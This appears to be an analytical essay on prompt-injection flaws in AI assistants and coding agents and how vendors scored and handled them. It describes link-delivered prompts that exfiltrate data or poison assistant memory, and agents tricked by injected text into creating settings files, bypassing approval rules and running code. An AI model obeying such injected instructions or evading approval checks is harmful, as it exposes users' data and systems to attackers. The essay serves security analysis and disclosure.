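Many assistants accept links that contain a question. Opening such a link starts a chat with the question already in the input box. This saves typing, but it also lets anyone who writes a link write the first message of someone else's conversation.

Varonis Threat Labs used this feature against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. *Reprompt* (Dolev Taler, 2026) describes an attack that needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The victim had to be signed in, but did not have to type anything or install a plugin. Copilot then processed the attacker's text as though the victim had entered it. Copilot's protections against leaking data covered only the first request in a series, and the attacker's server could send further instructions as the exchange went on. The attack could continue even after the victim closed the chat.

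The click gave the attacker access to the victim's Copilot, so the attacker could ask it about the victim's location, recent files and past conversations. Copilot received both Russell's text and Reprompt's as ordinary user input, so the input channel cannot explain why Microsoft rejected Russell's report and fixed Reprompt. The difference is that Reprompt sent one person's data to another. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The flaw did not expose business customers on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

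Taler also contrasts Reprompt with EchoLeak because only EchoLeak requires the victim to ask Copilot something. But Reprompt requires the victim to open something from the attacker, which EchoLeak does not, so each attack needs one ordinary action from the victim.

LayerX, a browser security company, had already reported a similar attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and named it CometJacking. Taler credits LayerX with earlier work on the same link feature in Perplexity. LayerX said a single click could make Comet's assistant gather data from services the user had connected, such as email, and send it to an outsider. Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact and marked the report as not applicable.

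If LayerX described the attack correctly, that ruling is hard to defend. After the click, an outsider could read some of the victim's email that they couldn't read before, which is a gain in access under any reading of CVSS. The misunderstanding may have arisen partly because one researcher plays both attacker and victim in a proof of concept, so a demonstration of a malicious link can look like a user giving odd instructions to their own browser. Researchers can make a report harder to dismiss in this way by describing the attacker and victim as separate people and specifying which data passes from one to the other.

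### How much a click lowers the score

Varonis found two more Copilot flaws that can be exploited in attacks starting with a link, and Microsoft published a CVSS vector for each. SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), disclosed in June 2026, affected the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot for businesses. It exposed any data the signed-in employee could access, including email, calendar entries and indexed files. CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) affected Copilot Personal. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on August 18, 2026 (Varonis, *CoSnitch*, 2026).

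The table compares Microsoft's scores for these flaws with its score for EchoLeak. The newer vectors come from OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (both 2026). In all three, the attacker is remote and needs no privileges, and Attack Complexity is Low.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot a question | Clicked a link | Clicked a link |
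| User Interaction | None | Required | Required |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None | High |
| Availability | None | None | High |
| Base score (3.1) | 9.3 | 6.5 | 8.8 |

The required click explains less than half of the gap between SearchLeak's score of 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3, although The Next Web attributes SearchLeak's score to it. SearchLeak's vector would score 7.5 without the click. Adding user interaction to EchoLeak's vector lowers its score from 9.3 to 8.2, and the remaining drop to 6.5 comes from how Microsoft rated Scope and integrity.

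Those choices are hard to reconcile. In both flaws, Copilot disclosed mail and documents held in other Microsoft services, yet Microsoft decided that only EchoLeak's damage crossed into another security authority. Microsoft gives no reason in the one-sentence description in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). If Microsoft had set Scope as it did for EchoLeak and changed nothing else, SearchLeak would have scored 7.4 (High) instead of 6.5 (Medium).

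CoSnitch's vector is odd in the opposite direction, because it includes an impact on availability although nothing in Varonis's report involves making Copilot unavailable. The high ratings for confidentiality and integrity are understandable, since Varonis showed that an attacker could read data and write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory. With availability set to None, the score would be 8.1. Both flaws begin with one click on a Copilot link, and the 2.3-point difference between their scores comes entirely from judgements about impact.

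Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical internally, according to The Next Web. Its CVSS rating is Medium, and Microsoft's published table for AI flaws would make it Important, one level below Critical. The table reserves Critical for prompt injection that needs no user interaction and rates flaws that need one or more clicks as Important. Microsoft describes the table as guidance and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so the Critical rating doesn't break its rules.

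Varonis reports that a Copilot link normally only fills in the prompt, so the user still has to press Enter, but CoSnitch used an undocumented option that ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded. This made the attack much more realistic, because a victim who must press Enter has a chance to read the text first. CVSS 3.1 rates user interaction as Required in both cases. CVSS 4.0 could distinguish them, since consciously submitting the attacker's text would be active interaction, while opening a page that submits it unseen is closer to passive.

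CVSS analysts assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target, so the option's obscurity would not raise Attack Complexity. Varonis's researchers learned of the option from Copilot, which described it while explaining why automatic execution would not work. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that without linked accounts such as Gmail, the attack reached only what the victim had shared with Copilot in their sessions. A CVSS analyst scores the product as though the accounts were linked, so the score of 8.8 overstates the danger to someone who has linked none.

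### "Summarize with AI" links

All of these attacks were demonstrations, and Varonis said it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. But people do click links that put text into their assistant's input box, and businesses already take advantage of this.

Microsoft's security researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Many ran when a visitor clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. The visitor would get the summary, but the prompt also included an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

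Every company Microsoft found was a legitimate business, and one was a security vendor. Several free tools generate such links, and their makers advertise them as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers. This is an almost pure case of user-initiated injection. The user clicks willingly and wants part of what the prompt asks for, but hasn't agreed to the rest and probably hasn't seen it.

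These findings are good evidence that links can deliver prompts to ordinary users, but much weaker evidence of harm. Microsoft counted distinct prompts and did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. It found that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer worked in Copilot. No company in the sample tried to steal data. In CVSS terms, the user suffers a small loss of integrity, because the assistant may now give biased advice, and no loss of confidentiality.

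The study weakens one common argument for dismissing proofs of concept like Reprompt, that users are unlikely to do what the attack requires of them. An attacker could disguise a harmful link as one of these buttons, and visitors have little reason to examine a button that works as labeled.

### What qualifies under Microsoft's rules

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) introduced separate severity ratings for AI flaws. In the current table, Microsoft rates prompt injection by its result. An attack that lets someone take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf, is Critical if it needs no user interaction and Important if it needs one or more clicks. Microsoft separately lists attacks that only influence the assistant's output, and the promotional links seem to belong there.

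The words "another user" in Microsoft's rule apply the gain-in-access rule before anyone calculates a score. They exclude a person who manipulates only their own session, but not a case where someone submits an attacker's text by mistake, because the attacker then obtains another user's data. Microsoft's rule therefore treats Russell's reports and Reprompt differently, for the same reason that CVSS does.

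Bounties have narrower conditions. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers can earn between $250 and $30,000 for flaws rated Moderate or higher. Microsoft normally pays nothing for the following:

- prompt injection with no security impact on anyone but the attacker
- attempts to leak the system prompt
- flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions"
- types of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating broad mitigations

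Microsoft applied the same exclusions in a separate Microsoft 365 Copilot programme, which ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026 and was open only to participants in a hacking event. Microsoft may still fix a flaw that earns no bounty, and may credit the researcher publicly.

"Extensive or unlikely" is the vaguest of these conditions, and Microsoft does not define it. Requiring one click evidently does not disqualify a flaw from recognition, since SearchLeak and CoSnitch both received CVE records. Pasting is a less certain case. Someone who copies a useful-looking prompt from a forum may paste hidden instructions into their assistant, and Microsoft's own researchers list tricking users into pasting as a way to poison an assistant's memory. A bounty reviewer could still call it unlikely. Under CVSS, the need to paste something, as in self-XSS, only lowers the score.

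The exclusion for broad mitigations gives Microsoft even more discretion. Every vendor is working on general defences against prompt injection, so a strict reviewer could apply the exclusion to almost any injection report. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to describe a flaw as something more specific than prompt injection.

### Where the flaw lies

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker argues that prompt injection is usually just the way an attack is delivered. He estimates that about 95% of the time, the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after an injection succeeds.

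Thacker imagines an attacker who emails hostile instructions to a user whose assistant reads their email. The attacker could obtain the user's data if the application automatically loads images from any address, sends email without approval, or fetches any web address the model produces. The injection is much the same in each case, but each flaw has its own fix. Developers can restrict where images come from, require approval for outgoing messages, and let the model open only addresses the user has supplied. Filtering the hostile email would reduce all three risks but would not reliably remove any of them.

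Reviewers who see "prompt injection" in several reports may close all but one as duplicates, even though the developer would have to fix each flaw separately. Thacker says this has cost him and other researchers money. Researchers also have reason to be specific because Microsoft's maximum award depends on the type of flaw. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a Critical flaw it classes as inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection. The maximum is $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. If a report qualifies under several headings, Microsoft pays the highest single award.

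Thacker's account fits the link-based flaws well. Reprompt relied on a safeguard that applied only to the first request, and CoSnitch relied on an option that ran prompts without confirmation. A developer can fix either flaw without teaching the model to recognise every hostile instruction. Thacker's account also explains why Russell's reports failed, since none identified a missing safeguard that would have stopped one person from harming another.

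Thacker accepts that for the remaining 5%, the injection is itself the vulnerability. Suppose a company uses AI to read security logs and raise alerts, and an attacker writes text into the logs that makes the AI ignore a real intrusion. The harm is the wrong judgement, so restricting the model's tools would not help. A person could check every log entry, but then the company would not need the AI. The promotional links come close to this exception because they are meant to bias the assistant's advice. Requiring confirmation before the assistant stores a memory would prevent the lasting effect, but not a biased answer in the current conversation.

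In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Daniel Miessler (2025) replies to Thacker that prompt injection is always a vulnerability. He argues mainly by comparison with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form reaches a database and runs as a command. Security professionals consider SQL injection a vulnerability, not just a delivery route, because the database doesn't reliably separate data from commands. Language models have a similar problem separating data from instructions, so Miessler thinks consistency requires calling prompt injection a vulnerability too.

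Miessler also compares an AI application to the Pope, who has to walk among crowds. Being close to thousands of strangers is a vulnerability even if the job requires it, and calling it one encourages people to look for alternatives, such as a body double. Similarly, people who accept injection as unavoidable may stop looking for designs that separate instructions from data.

The comparison with SQL injection holds better for the cause than for the consequences. Miessler acknowledges in a note that database programmers can use parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart, and that ordinary language has no equivalent. Someone who reports SQL injection in a product has found that its developer failed to take a known precaution, while someone who reports that a language model follows injected text has found a weakness shared by every product built on such models. A CVE record helps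 people repair or avoid a particular product, so it suits reports of SQL injection better.

Microsoft classifies SearchLeak and CoSnitch as command injection, under the catalogue heading "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command". The category is an awkward fit because instructions in plain English have no special elements, such as the quotation marks or semicolons in conventional commands, that a program can strip out or mark as harmless.

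Miessler and Thacker disagree less about bounties than their titles suggest. Miessler agrees that a bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because bounty programmes exist to fix particular problems. A company's security team has the wider job of managing all of a system's risks, including those nobody can fix yet. On this view, Microsoft could be right to close the reports even if Russell is right that Copilot has a weakness.

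In mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, security researcher Michael Bargury questions whether private reporting helps at all. Bargury argues that blocking one prompt protects users very little, since researchers often find another the same day, and that a vendor that then announces a fix gives customers false confidence. Bargury would treat hostile prompts like malware. Defenders quickly publish a new virus's fingerprint so that others can block it, rather than privately reporting the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. They accept that general-purpose computers will always be able to run harmful programs.

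iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes a case in Bargury's favour, a self-propagating injection that survived months of attempted mitigation. Varonis's three findings look like further support, because they all start with a link that carries a prompt. But The Next Web, writing before CoSnitch became public, overstated the pattern when it described EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as a series in which each attack got past protections that the previous fix should have put in place. SearchLeak affected the business product, which Reprompt had never touched, and Varonis reported CoSnitch a month before Microsoft patched Reprompt.

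Bargury makes an exception for flaws in an agent's architecture, where he thinks disclosure does help. Reprompt and CoSnitch both fall under this exception, because Microsoft could change how long a safeguard lasts or whether a link runs by itself, and users were safer if attackers did not learn of the weakness first. His own argument also weakens his comparison to malware. A fingerprint identifies an exact copy of a malicious file, but an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds, so publishing a prompt gives defenders little to block. Publication would mainly serve his other purpose of showing customers what an agent could do under someone else's control.

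## GitHub Copilot and Cursor: flaws that let a coding agent change its own settings

Coding agents can edit the files in a software project, and some of those files contain settings that control what the agent may run. Vendors usually include a dialog that asks the user to approve risky actions, but it offers little protection if injected text can make the agent change those settings without asking.

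In August 2025, GitHub Copilot and Cursor received CVE records for flaws that let a coding agent change its own settings. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and is separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot that EchoLeak affected. Cursor is a code editor built for programming with AI. Both vendors accepted the reports and fixed the flaws. But Microsoft scored the Copilot attack as local, while both bodies that scored the Cursor attack classed it as a network attack.

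### The two records

The details below come from Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the CVE Program's record of the same title (2025), and the CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025). All vectors use CVSS 3.1.

| | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE-2025-54135 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022 | Cursor |
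| CNA | Microsoft | GitHub |
| Number reserved | July 9, 2025 | July 16, 2025 |
| Record published | August 12, 2025 | August 5, 2025 |
| Fixed version | 17.14.12 | 1.3.9 |
| CNA's vector, exploitability metrics | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:N |
| CNA's vector, scope and impact metrics | S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H |
| CNA's score | 7.8 (High) | 8.6 (High) |
| NIST's vector, exploitability metrics | None | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N |
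| NIST's vector, scope and impact metrics | None | S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H |
| NIST's score | None | 9.8 (Critical) |

Microsoft's description attributes the Copilot flaw to "special elements used in a command", the same awkward category it later used for SearchLeak, and mentions neither prompt injection nor settings. Wiz, a security company, gives more detail in its vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2025-53773*. It reports that Copilot could modify project files, including a settings file, without the user's approval, and that an attacker could exploit this by planting instructions in source code.

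Microsoft credited the researchers Johann Rehberger, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk. It rated the exploit code "Unproven", which lowers the score to 6.8 (Medium) when the temporal metrics are included. Within hours, the CVE Program had added a link to Rehberger's write-up, which the NVD labels an exploit. A "Proof-of-Concept" rating would raise the temporal score to 7.0 (High).

The Cursor record is much more specific. The flaw concerned the file that lists a project's connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI agents to outside tools and data. Cursor required approval before its agent edited an existing MCP file, but not before the agent created one. If a project had no such file, injected text could make the agent create one and run code on the user's machine through it.

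Aim Labs, which also found EchoLeak, described the failure differently. In its account, quoted by SC Media, a suggested edit took effect before the user responded, so rejecting it came too late. Aim reported the flaw on July 7 and said version 1.3 contained the fix, but the CVE record lists every version below 1.3.9 as affected. Users are safer following the record because it counts more versions as vulnerable.

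### Why the Cursor scores differ

GitHub and NIST agree that an attacker could exploit the Cursor flaw over the network without user interaction. They disagree about Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and Scope.

GitHub doesn't explain its High rating for Attack Complexity, but it could be supported by the attack's two preconditions: the project must not already have an MCP settings file, and the attacker needs a way to inject instructions. Cursor described the flaw as dangerous "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability" in an advisory quoted by SecurityWeek. FIRST's rules better support NIST's Low rating. Under those rules, analysts assume that any reasonable configuration the attack needs is in place, and it is ordinary for a project not to have an MCP settings file. FIRST also lets analysts score a chain of vulnerabilities as a whole, and any agent that reads untrusted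 text is exposed to prompt injection.

The two bodies disagree about what privileges an attacker needs, which depends on where the hostile text comes from. An attacker might need an account to post in a company's chat system, but not to put text on a public web page. Neither body has published its reasoning.

GitHub is inconsistent about Scope. On the same day, it published a record for a second Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-54130, which involved the editor's settings file instead of the MCP file. The CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025) scores that flaw 7.5, with Scope Unchanged. The other metrics are the same for both flaws, so Scope alone accounts for the difference of about a point. NIST scored both flaws 9.8, as NVD's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) shows.

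Unchanged is probably the better Scope value for both flaws. In an example from FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), a malicious PDF lets an attacker damage other files on the victim's computer, and Scope stays Unchanged because the PDF reader has no security authority of its own. FIRST also rules out a Scope change where users already have a legitimate path to the affected resources. That rule seems to apply to Cursor, whose users can let the agent run commands on their machines, even if its approval dialogs count as a security authority, as someone could argue.

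GitHub's severity score is slightly miscalculated. The CVSS formula gives 8.5 for GitHub's vector, and the NVD displays that score, but the CNA's entry and SecurityWeek both list 8.6.

### How remote text becomes a Local attack

Microsoft called the Copilot flaw "remote code execution" but rated its Attack Vector as Local. Microsoft explains that "remote" refers to the location of the attacker, who could be anywhere, while the attack itself takes place on the victim's machine.

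This follows FIRST's convention, kept in version 4.0, that a malicious document opened from disk is a Local attack however it arrived, since it could have come on a USB drive. Microsoft's choice is reasonable when a developer downloads a project and asks Copilot to work on it, because that is much like opening an infected Word document.

The convention is a much worse fit for an agent that fetches content itself. It assumes that one program receives the file and a separate, flawed program opens it. An agent that reads a web page or collects messages through MCP does both, which points to a Network attack vector under FIRST's rules. The user also may never choose the page or message that carries the injection.

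Tripwire quotes a useful precedent, a CVSS scoring note on a flaw in Google Chrome's built-in PDF viewer. The victim could load a malicious PDF from the web or from a disk, and the attack is scored as Network. Many coding agents can likewise read hostile text from a local file or fetch it from elsewhere. Network is the better choice when both routes work, but Local still makes sense when the agent can only read files the user has already downloaded.

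The choice of Attack Vector and User Interaction values accounts for the whole gap between Microsoft's score of 7.8 for Copilot and NIST's 9.8 for Cursor, because the two vectors are otherwise identical. Changing only Attack Vector to Network would raise the Copilot score to 8.8, and changing only User Interaction to None would raise it to 8.4. CISA gave both flaws the same SSVC assessment: no known exploitation, not automatable, and total technical impact.

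The User Interaction rating is also debatable. Microsoft chose Required for Copilot because a user must "trigger the payload in the application". For Cursor, the record establishes only that the user did not have to approve the change. The user presumably still had to give the agent a task, which looks like participation under the 3.1 wording. If the rating were changed to Required, NIST's score for Cursor would fall to 8.8 and GitHub's to 8.0. None is easier to defend for an agent in an automated build system, which may start with no user present.

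Microsoft has not applied the document convention consistently to later flaws in Copilot and Visual Studio Code, its free code editor:

- In November 2025, it scored CVE-2025-62453 as Local. In Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker with access to a code repository places a malicious file there and waits for a user to ask Copilot to review it.
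- That same month, it scored CVE-2025-64660 as Network. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) lists it at 8.0, with a description that mentions improper access control but not how the attack reaches the victim.
- In May 2026, it scored CVE-2026-41109 as Network, although the attacker has to persuade a user to open a malicious package file. This is very close to FIRST's example of a Local attack.
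- In June 2026, it scored CVE-2026-45482 as Local, although the description in STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) has the attacker disclosing information "over a network".

The June score is the hardest to reconcile with FIRST's guidance. FIRST tells analysts to choose Network or Adjacent whenever an attack needs a network connection to succeed, even if it starts locally. Its example is a local program tricked into sending sensitive data to an attacker's server. If the flaw needs a connection to disclose data, as the description suggests, rating it as Network would raise its score from 8.4 to 9.8.

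### Why the vendors accepted the reports

The Cursor flaw was easy to accept as a vulnerability because Cursor already had a rule that its agent must ask before editing certain files. The agent could evade the rule by creating a file instead of editing one. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers the violation of an explicit security policy, and an approval requirement is a clear example of such a policy. Accepting the flaw therefore didn't require deciding whether prompt injection is a vulnerability in general.

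When an attack gets past a safeguard that the product promised, developers also have a specific flaw to fix. Cursor could require approval for creating the file without teaching a model to recognise every hostile instruction. Approval matters because models are still easy to fool. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, quoted by The Stack, found that injected instructions reliably fooled even Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model in a test of Copilot Chat. Stepankin concluded that people still need to monitor what the model does.

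The explanation for Copilot is partly an inference. Wiz reports that the agent changed files without approval, but Microsoft's advisory does not mention a broken approval rule. Microsoft could also have accepted the report only because the attacker could run code on a developer's computer, which is serious regardless of what the vendor has promised.

CVE-2026-41109 is a better test because Microsoft states which safeguard failed. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack that gets past checks that "require user approval for sensitive locations" and changes protected files without the user's knowledge or consent. Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 and fixed it in Visual Studio Code 1.119.1. This supports the broken-promise explanation, although the high impact ratings mean severity could have influenced the decision here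 too.

The November 2025 flaw that Microsoft scored as Local helps distinguish between the two explanations. Microsoft rated it only 5.0, with no impact on confidentiality or availability, but still assigned a CVE number and issued a fix. The attack bypassed the editor's promised protections for sensitive files, which was evidently enough for Microsoft to treat it as a vulnerability without a claim that the attacker could take over the machine.

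The promise can also be a limit on where the agent may write, rather than a person's approval. In August 2026, Microsoft accepted CVE-2026-65675, a flaw that works only if the user has let the agent edit files without asking. According to Microsoft's *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), hostile content could make the agent write outside the folder the user had opened. The user had given up approving edits, but the agent was still supposed to stay inside that folder. Microsoft rated Attack Complexity Low even though the attack requires that mode, as FIRST's rule about assuming a reasonable configuration suggests it should.

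The explanation also fits a report that Microsoft initially rejected. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* says Microsoft considered the behaviour part of the "intended design of workspace trust", the system that asks users whether they trust a project folder. If the user had already trusted the folder, Microsoft could say it had promised no further protection. Tenable replied in October 2025 that it could still reproduce the problem, and Microsoft passed the information to its engineers. By contrast, Claude Code flaws that took effect before the trust prompt appeared are easier to classify as broken promises, since the user had not yet agreed to anything.

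According to sarelta, in *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*, injected text could make Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, download and run malware without approval. GitHub validated the findings but called them a known issue that does "not present a significant security risk". The account is a brief summary on a news aggregator, so it may omit a condition that mattered to GitHub. If the account is accurate, showing that an attack breaks an approval rule makes a report easier to accept but does not guarantee acceptance.

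The table lists the preconditions that the vendors or CNAs stated for the main cases.

| Product | Score | Attack Vector | User Interaction | Stated preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio (CVE-2025-53773) | 7.8 | Local | Required | The user triggers the payload in the application |
| Cursor (CVE-2025-54135) | 8.6 from GitHub, 9.8 from NIST | Network | None | The attacker has a separate prompt injection, and the MCP settings file does not exist yet |
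| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code (CVE-2026-41109) | 8.8 | Network | Required | The user opens a malicious package file |
| Copilot Chat (CVE-2026-65675) | 7.1 | Network | Required | The user has turned on automatic approval of edits |

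## Claude Desktop Extensions: a researcher's 10 out of 10 and a vendor's refusal

Microsoft and Cursor fixed flaws that let a coding agent get around an approval rule. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to patch Claude Desktop against an attack because, in its view, the user had already waived approval.

Claude Desktop is the version of Anthropic's assistant that runs as a program on the user's computer. Users can add extensions to it. Each extension contains an MCP server, a small program that connects Claude to a service or to the computer itself. Extensions can do anything the user's account can do, because they do not run in a sandbox, which would limit what they can access.

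LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which a user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained hostile instructions, and Claude followed them, running code through a second extension. LayerX, the browser security company that reported CometJacking, called the attack zero-click, scored it 10 out of 10, and said it affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions.

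Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute that the attack worked. The disagreement was over how severe the attack was and who should prevent it.

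### What the attack needed

Anthropic's spokesperson said the victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". Two analyses by the security vendor Geordie, *Technical Advisory* (2026) and *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, add further conditions. The table compares these conditions with LayerX's report.

| Precondition | Who states it | How LayerX treats it |
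|---|---|---|
| The user has switched on the Google Calendar connector and signed in | Geordie | As normal use |
| The user has installed an extension that can run commands | Anthropic and Geordie | Mentions "local executors" early, but names the extension, Desktop Commander, only near the end and never says that it is an optional extra |
| The user has let that extension run without asking | Anthropic | Leaves it out |
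| The attacker can get an event into the victim's calendar | Geordie | Takes it for granted |
| The user asks Claude to deal with calendar events | LayerX and Geordie | States it, but does not count it as user interaction |

The permission to run without prompts matters most. LayerX says no confirmation prompt appeared and blames a lack of safeguards in Claude. By Anthropic's account, no prompt appeared because the user had turned prompts off for that tool. According to a Model Context Protocol setup guide for Claude Desktop, all actions need the user's explicit approval, which supports Anthropic's account of the normal behaviour. LayerX does not state in its report which permissions its test machine had.

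The same omission weakens a comparison that Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, made for CSO Online. Paz had tested Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Microsoft's Copilot, and said they ask permission before going beyond the user's instruction, whereas Claude might not. If Claude had standing permission in that test and the other agents did not, Paz was comparing permission settings as well as products.

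### A score from the researcher

LayerX writes that the vulnerability "earned" its 10, but Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned the score himself. FIRST allows this if the researcher also publishes the vector string, which LayerX's report does not include. Readers can still work out most of it, because a 10.0 under CVSS 3.1 requires the scorer to judge that the attacker is remote, faces no obstacle, needs no privileges, needs no help from a user, and causes damage that crosses into another security authority.

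Underhill (2026), in *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability*, explains that LayerX chose a CVSS score of 10.0 because the attack needs no clicks or explicit approval and the victim does not notice until it is over. The last reason should not affect the score, because CVSS has no metric for whether the victim notices.

Paz said he had used versions 3.0 and 4.0. Under version 3.0, required configuration settings count toward Attack Complexity, so the need for a second extension would justify a High rating and lower the score from 10 to 9.0. Version 4.0 has an Attack Requirements metric, where an analyst could also count the extension. Version 3.1 is the only one in which analysts assume any reasonable configuration and have no other metric for it. LayerX's case for ignoring the setup is therefore strongest under version 3.1, which Paz did not name, though he may have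 meant the whole 3.x series.

Later coverage did not always make clear that LayerX had assigned the score itself. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reported that the vulnerability "scored a 10 out of 10" on a widely used industry standard. A third-party advisory, *MNSA-2026-001 Claude Desktop Extensions Zero-Click RCE* (2026), labelled the score "self-assessed by LayerX".

The claim about the number of users also became more alarming as others repeated it. LayerX does not explain how it arrived at 10,000 active users, or say how many of them had both a calendar connector and a tool that runs commands. The demonstrated attack could work only on users who had both and, according to Anthropic, had also turned off the prompts. Yet OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents,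 describes a flaw that lets attackers "compromise over 10,000 users' systems". Underhill found no public evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### Rescoring the attack

The table starts from LayerX's score of 10.0 and changes one judgement at a time, keeping each earlier change. Neither company published the lower scores, which come from the CVSS 3.1 formula. All three impact ratings stay High because an attacker who can run code as the user can read, change or delete that user's files.

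| Judgement | Exploitability | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As LayerX claimed | 3.887 | 1.08 × (6.048 + 3.887), capped at 10 | 10.0 (Critical) |
| The user's request counts as interaction | 2.835 | 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.835) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| The Attack Vector is also Local | 1.835 | 1.08 × (6.048 + 1.835) | 8.6 (High) |
| Scope is also Unchanged | 1.835 | 5.873 + 1.835 | 7.8 (High) |

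The first change is the easiest to defend. As with EchoLeak, nothing happens until the victim asks the assistant for something, and LayerX's victim also told Claude to act on whatever it found in the calendar. Geordie makes a useful comparison with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in common server software that also scored 10.0. With Log4Shell, an attacker could run code by sending a request, without anyone else doing anything.

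Changing the Attack Vector to Local is harder to justify, and Network is the better value. The convention for infected documents does not fit because the flaw is in Claude Desktop, which fetches the calendar event through its own connector and then treats it as a task. Desktop Commander is a separate program, but it is not the flawed part, because it is meant to run commands.

LayerX's own complaint supports the change to Scope. The company calls the attack a "trust boundary violation", but it also objects that nothing separates Claude's low-risk connectors from its high-risk ones. Without that separation, the damage has no boundary to cross. The extensions run with the user's privileges, much like the PDF reader in FIRST's example of Scope Unchanged. On Anthropic's account, the attack also stayed within what Claude's permission settings allowed, so it would not have crossed a boundary even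 if those settings counted as a separate security authority.

With a Network vector, user interaction and Scope Unchanged, the attack scores 8.8. Microsoft gave the same score to a Visual Studio Code flaw that required the user to open a malicious package file. The full set of changes lowers the score to 7.8 and gives the same vector Microsoft chose for its August 2025 GitHub Copilot flaw. LayerX's 10 is therefore too high, but even the lowest of these scores is well inside the High band.

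Geordie reached a similar score of 7.7 in CVSS 4.0, with Attack Requirements set to Present and User Interaction set to Passive. Geordie calls this a base score, although the vector also includes the proof-of-concept value for Exploit Maturity, which is a Threat metric. Geordie's other analysis estimates 7.6 to 8.0 after allowing for the configuration and the user's request.

Geordie nevertheless rated the attack Medium overall, after combining the CVSS score with a separate score designed for AI systems. It argued partly that the attack is not new, since any agent with a similar pair of tools has the same weakness. That fairly answers LayerX's claim that the flaw is notable for its novelty, but a familiar attack can do as much damage as a new one. Geordie's stronger reason is that the attack needs a particular setup. Michael Bell, chief executive of Suzu Labs, made the same point in Expert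 Insights' *Claude Desktop Extensions Expose Over 10,000 Users To RCE Vulnerability* (2026), saying that the score of 10 "needs context" because Claude Desktop alone is not enough for the attack to work.

### Was the configuration reasonable?

Anthropic argued that users are responsible for the result because they choose which tools to install and what those tools may do. None of these scores can settle that objection, because a base score measures severity under a given configuration, not who is to blame for the configuration. LayerX could be right that the attack is severe, and Anthropic could still be right that users are responsible for preventing it.

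CVSS 3.1 lets analysts assume only a reasonable configuration, which FIRST defines partly as one that most informed people would consider "ordinary or usual in the circumstances". If the setup fails that test, analysts should not assume it, and LayerX's score has no basis.

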